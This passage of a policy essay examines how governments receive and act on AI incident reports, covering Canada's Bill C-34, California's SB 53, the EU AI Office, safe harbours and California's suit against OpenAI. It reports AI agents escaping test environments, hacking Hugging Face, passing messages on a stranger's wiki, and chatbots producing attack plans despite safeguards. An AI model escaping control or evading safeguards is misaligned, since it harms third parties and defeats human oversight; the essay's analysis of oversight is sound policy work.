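On reporting to the police, the bill requires only disclosure. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), each regulated chatbot company must publish a safety plan that includes its criteria and processes, "if any", for notifying the RCMP or another police force about a risk of death or serious injury. It must also give statistics on the notifications it makes. A company with no such criteria could apparently comply by saying so. This is much closer to what Geist asked for in February than to what Eby wanted.

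The crisis rules probably would not have prevented the shooting. If OpenAI's figures are right, ChatGPT had already recommended professional help to the shooter hundreds of times. A forced interruption and a conversation with a person might have worked better than another recommendation. But someone who presents a shooting as fiction may not have expressed an intention.

Critics fear that the bill will increase surveillance anyway. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions*, an article by an officer of a Canadian civil liberties group, argues that companies must monitor every conversation to know when to interrupt one. It also predicts that companies will report doubtful cases to the police for fear of fines, which can reach C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

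The first objection is partly right. Osler notes that the bill does not require companies to search for harmful content, but a chatbot has to recognise what a user has said before it can interrupt. However, the model already processes every message to answer it, so no employee needs to read anything. False alarms also do far less harm than they would if the company called the police. If the software in the example wrongly flagged 10,000 people, they would only see an unwanted helpline number. So it makes sense to interrupt conversations at a much lower threshold than the threshold for calling the police.

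The second objection doesn't account for the bill's lack of a penalty for failing to notify the police. Companies might still report more people because they must publish how many they report, and a company that had reported no one would look careless after an attack. The government's legal review, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill affects.

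Much of the bill's effect depends on regulations that do not yet exist. They would exempt chatbots made only for certain purposes and set the number of users above which the bill covers a chatbot. They could also add further emergency measures, and a future government might conceivably use that power to require reports to the police. Parliament should decide openly whether to impose such an intrusive duty, and should write the threshold for reporting into the law.

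The bill is still before the House of Commons. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes an opposition member who said the government estimates that the new regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. Chatbot companies may therefore keep setting their own thresholds for several years.

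### Which companies could a duty reach?

A company can have a duty to report users only if it can see what they write or learns of it some other way. OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, so it has both the conversations and the account details. When another firm builds a chatbot on a developer's model, the developer may see the messages, but only the firm knows who wrote them, and the firm may have nobody qualified to judge a threat. The law could require the developer to alert the firm to a serious threat, and the firm to review it and report the user if warranted. If the firm failed to respond, the developer could report what it had.

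A cloud provider that only rents out computers could report little beyond the complaints it receives. A hosting platform could report threats made to chatbots running on its own machines, but not threats made to a downloaded model. Bill C-34 covers only chatbots that the public can reach online, so it excludes a private copy on a home computer.

Some people planning an attack would switch to a private model to avoid detection, but others wouldn't think of it or have the skill. The Tumbler Ridge shooter, for example, opened another ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned her. A legal duty on large services to report users to the police could therefore still catch some attackers. Better detection of banned users who return would help with or without that duty.

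A duty to report known threats would again favour companies that don't look for them. If a competitor of OpenAI never read such conversations, a plaintiff couldn't cite its reviewers' concerns as evidence that it knew of a threat. To avoid this, a law could require large chatbot services to screen for serious threats, have trained people review the results and record the reasons for each decision. It could then protect companies that followed these steps from liability for honest mistakes, including decisions not to report someone. When a user runs a model on a private computer, there is no company to carry out these steps, so any warning would have to come from people who know the user.

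## Which duties fall to governments?

A company that finds a fraudster among its customers can close his account, but it can't arrest him or find out whether he has moved to a competitor. A government can punish him, make companies hand over their records, and combine records from companies that can't see each other's data.

Governments can gather evidence that companies may not be free to share with each other. Suppose a gang uses one company's model to write fraudulent letters to pensioners, sends them through another company's app and collects the money at a bank. The developer has the drafts, the app company has the addresses and the bank has the name of an account holder. Privacy law and contracts limit what they may tell each other, but police with a court order can collect all of it. A regulator can then warn other developers, while the first developer might hesitate to warn them if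 doing so revealed its own mistakes.

Governments can also produce evidence themselves. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that the chatbots developed detailed plans for attacks despite their safeguards. Such a test shows what a user could do, but a government would need the companies' logs to learn how many users have tried.

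### California's Office of Emergency Services

Under SB 53, AI incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for these reports and for large developers' summaries of internal risks.

Under SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, Cal OES or the state's Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Cal OES must limit access to the summaries of internal risks to staff with a specific need to know, and LawAI finds no authority in the law to share those summaries.

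The list of permitted recipients doesn't include other developers, and LawAI thinks it only arguably includes other states. If a developer reported that an agent had escaped through a flaw in widely used testing software, Cal OES could send the report to the Governor but not to other developers using that software. Yet the office already pays for Californian public bodies to join a national network that shares warnings about cyberattacks, which suggests it considers such warnings useful.

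SB 53 also gives Cal OES no power to demand a follow-up report or a technical investigation. If a developer's short statement leaves out which safeguards were off, the office can ask, but the developer doesn't have to answer. The Attorney General and some other agencies have general powers to investigate. LawAI proposes letting Cal OES itself compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, examine its systems with the help of outside experts, and publish the findings. The proposal would also require developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. This requirement would cost developers fairly little, and it is urgent because investigators can't examine logs that a company has already deleted.

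California said the 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. On that view, Cal OES had no right to a report about the year's best-known AI incident, which a San Francisco company had caused. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

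### What Executive Order N-9-26 led to

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, required the state's Government Operations Agency to study at least four changes to the law. The agency had to consult Cal OES and national experts and submit recommendations by 16 November. Two days after the deadline, the governor's office published a summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

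| What the order asked about | The closest recommendation |
|---|---|
| Placing independent organisations inside large developers' laboratories for periodic audits | Independent testing throughout training, development and deployment |
| Having outsiders verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments | Baseline standards that the state sets for all AI developers, with independent verification |
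| A "kill switch" for frontier models, which outsiders would check regularly | Shutdown protocols, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| A definition of critical safety incidents that includes loss of control | Wider incident reporting |

The agency also recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

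None of this binds anyone until the Legislature acts. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, promised to move quickly. *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom said on 2 December he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for new safety laws before they pass. Mandatory checks would also need assessors. Under a law Newsom signed in September, California will certify independent organisations to assess AI models, but the September order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures.

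A power to order shutdowns would work well for closed models. For an open-weight model, the state could only order hosting platforms and cloud providers within its jurisdiction to stop offering it. Shutting down a popular model would also interrupt millions of lawful users, possibly including hospitals, so an emergency order should lapse within days unless a court extends it. Cal OES can't judge whether an emergency exists if developers can refuse to answer its questions, so the Legislature should give the agency the power to investigate before, or together with, any power to order a shutdown.

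### The EU's AI Office

The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers over developers. It can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model, and it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, the European Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A provider that refuses or gives misleading answers faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In October, the office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary documents insufficient, a kind of follow-up that Cal OES can't insist on.

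Legal powers are of limited use without enough specialists. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but some of them work on research funding and business support, so fewer would be available to investigate an escaped agent.

Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU countries to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if they have a confidentiality arrangement with them. Bastians and Herbosch see this as a way for the EU to tell American regulators what it learns from incident reports. Such an exchange would have been useful in July, because OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, while California's law may not have required a report.

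But sharing under the article is optional, and it is unclear whether a state agency such as Cal OES counts as another country's regulator. Information would also flow mainly in one direction, because SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include foreign governments. Cal OES could not send an incident report directly to the AI Office, or to Australia after an agent had broken into an Australian government website.

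### Protecting those who report

Reporting an incident can expose a company to penalties it might otherwise have escaped. American aviation has addressed this problem since the 1970s by letting pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. If a pilot files a report within ten days, the aviation regulator won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the violation from another source. This protection covers only inadvertent mistakes that involved no accident or crime, by pilots with no other violation in the previous five years.

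Such a "safe harbor" for AI companies may shield negligence. This is a bigger concern for AI than for aviation, because a careless pilot may die in the crash, whereas a developer that tests a dangerous model carelessly mostly endangers other people. But without any protection, a company may have good financial reasons to keep quiet.

Suppose a developer would owe a hypothetical $5 million in penalties if it reported an incident. If it hid the incident and was caught, it would owe another $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for a single failure to report. The developer therefore pays $5 million for certain if it reports, but $6 million only if it hides the incident and somebody finds out. Hiding the incident is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 83% (5 ÷ 6).

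| Rule | Cost of reporting | Cost if caught hiding | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine for hiding | $5 million | $6 million | 83% |
| The same fine, with a safe harbour that forgives $4 million | $1 million | $6 million | 17% |
| $20 million fine for hiding, with no safe harbour | $5 million | $25 million | 20% |

In this example, a larger fine encourages reporting almost as well as a safe harbour does, and the developer still pays in full for its negligence. But the fine works only on a developer that knows about the incident. A developer that finds and reports the incident owes $5 million for certain, while one that never looks owes it only if somebody else finds the incident. With the safe harbour, a developer that finds and reports the incident pays $1 million, so looking is worthwhile once an outsider's chance of finding it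 exceeds 20%.

The two could work together if the safe harbour had limits. EU aviation law withholds protection from people who break rules deliberately or show a serious disregard for an obvious risk. By the same standard, a developer would lose protection if it left a test environment connected to the internet after its own engineers had warned against it. The safe harbour should also reduce only the penalties a company owes the state. A hospital that has to rebuild its computer systems after an agent breaks in should still be able to claim the cost.

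Employees need protection too, since they may know about incidents that their company has decided not to report. SB 53 protects staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law might not cover an engineer without those duties who noticed agents passing messages on a stranger's wiki. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, but a worrying incident may not break any law.

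### California's case against OpenAI

Governments can also use laws that have nothing specifically to do with AI. On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two legal theories:

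- Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, California argues that OpenAI misled users and the public by promising secure and closely monitored tests.
- Under public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares, California argues that OpenAI's unsafe tests endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

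Neither theory depends on whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack.

California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also seeks the profits from the alleged violations, the return of money obtained improperly, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. The two defendants would together owe $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI, if the court counted 80 incidents, but $5 billion if it counted a million misled users.

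The complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of incident, the public had learned of only about a third of them through voluntary disclosure, even though OpenAI publishes more than many other companies do.

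The investigation also shows the limits of forcing companies to disclose information. The state served a subpoena on 30 September. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A judge can order a company to produce more, but that takes time, and other developers might need to know within days how an agent escaped.

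OpenAI says California's suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also points to the technical and independent reports it has published and to stronger safeguards. If other laboratories have the same problem, that is a good argument for a rule that covers all of them, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI described its tests as safer than they were.

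The case is only weeks old, and California still has to prove its allegations. Its public nuisance claim may be hard to win. A California appeal court upheld a public nuisance ruling against makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend public nuisance law to a maker of opioid painkillers.

The theory about misleading the public has a different weakness, because it depends on a company having promised something. A developer that said nothing about how it tests its models would be harder to sue. SB 53 partly solves this by requiring large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, which gives the state a written standard to hold them to.

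Similar suits over misuse would be harder to win. Here, OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack during a company test, so the state doesn't have to work out which company in a supply chain was involved. If a customer had used the model to defraud pensioners, the state would have to show what OpenAI contributed to the customer's crime.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Lawsuits usually begin after something has gone wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would involve outsiders earlier. Frontier laboratories would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside the company. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block risky training, and a laboratory might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger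 model to help build the next one.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it could see only what Anthropic agreed to show. Evaluators with a legal right of access would not have this problem. If the law allowed it, they could also search the logs, under strict privacy rules, for misuse that the company had missed.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that regulation comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control, for example because only the largest can afford to comply. Anthropic could benefit from a law that burdened smaller rivals, but a law that applied only to the few developers that spend enormous sums on training would exempt most of those rivals. The charge better fits California's recommendation of baseline standards for all AI developers, because the same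 paperwork would be much harder for a firm with ten employees than for Anthropic.

Capture can also happen through people, since evaluators who spend every day in a laboratory may come to share its assumptions or hope for a job there. Specialists are few, as the contributor list of *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, illustrates. One of its writers has since joined Cal OES, another Anthropic, and an adviser OpenAI. These moves aren't evidence of wrongdoing, and an agency with no experienced staff would be worse. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by having the regulator choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers, and by barring evaluators from working for a laboratory for a year or two after inspecting it.

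### Do agencies act on the reports they receive?

Lawmakers should apply the same evidence test to government agencies as to companies. They would need to know whether the agency received warnings, understood them, could have acted, and would have reduced the harm by acting.

There is almost no public evidence on any of this for Cal OES, except about its legal powers. The office's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That summary could be nearly empty if developers agree with the state that even the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold. California still has to decide how to sort incoming information about incidents, according to *Trust but Verify*.

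Older reporting systems also show that an agency can receive a report, or even act on it, without preventing any harm. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children could do nothing with a million of Amazon's reports. In the *Tarasoff* case, campus police detained a student after his therapist warned them, but then released him.

Agencies should also have a duty to publish evidence about their own work. Each year, Cal OES could report how many reports it received, how long they waited before a specialist read them, how many led to further questions, how many warnings it sent, and what developers changed as a result. These figures would show the difference between an agency that followed up 20 of 200 reports and one that filed all 200 without following up any. If the second agency asked for broader reporting duties, the Legislature should first find out why it had not used the reports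 it already had. The agency might have lacked staff or legal powers rather than interest.

### A state agency or a national one?

California can regulate AI developers directly because so many of them are there. According to Newsom's order, the state is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws while Congress hasn't acted, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

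Three state offices may each receive part of the evidence about the same problem without being able to combine it. A national agency could collect every report in one place, compare the reports with secret intelligence about foreign hackers, and contact the Australian government directly. Few state offices could compete with it for specialists.

No such agency exists in the United States. Duball writes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that in October the federal government was relying mainly on companies to regulate themselves under a framework President Trump had announced. Press reports at the time suggested that the Federal Trade Commission would step up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or to use it as a minimum that states may exceed.

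SB 53 already allows Cal OES to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for developers to follow instead, if its reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares that it will follow the federal standard then complies with SB 53 by meeting it, and any breach of that standard violates SB 53. This would avoid duplicate reports without letting a weaker federal rule replace the state's. However, the federal standard wouldn't have to require reports to California, so the state should secure an agreement to receive copies before designating a standard.

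California, New York and Illinois needn't wait for Congress before pooling what they know. LawAI recommends letting Cal OES share reports with agencies in other states that protect confidentiality equally well. If New York and Illinois passed matching rules, an investigator in any of the three states could check whether a developer's strange incident had also happened elsewhere.
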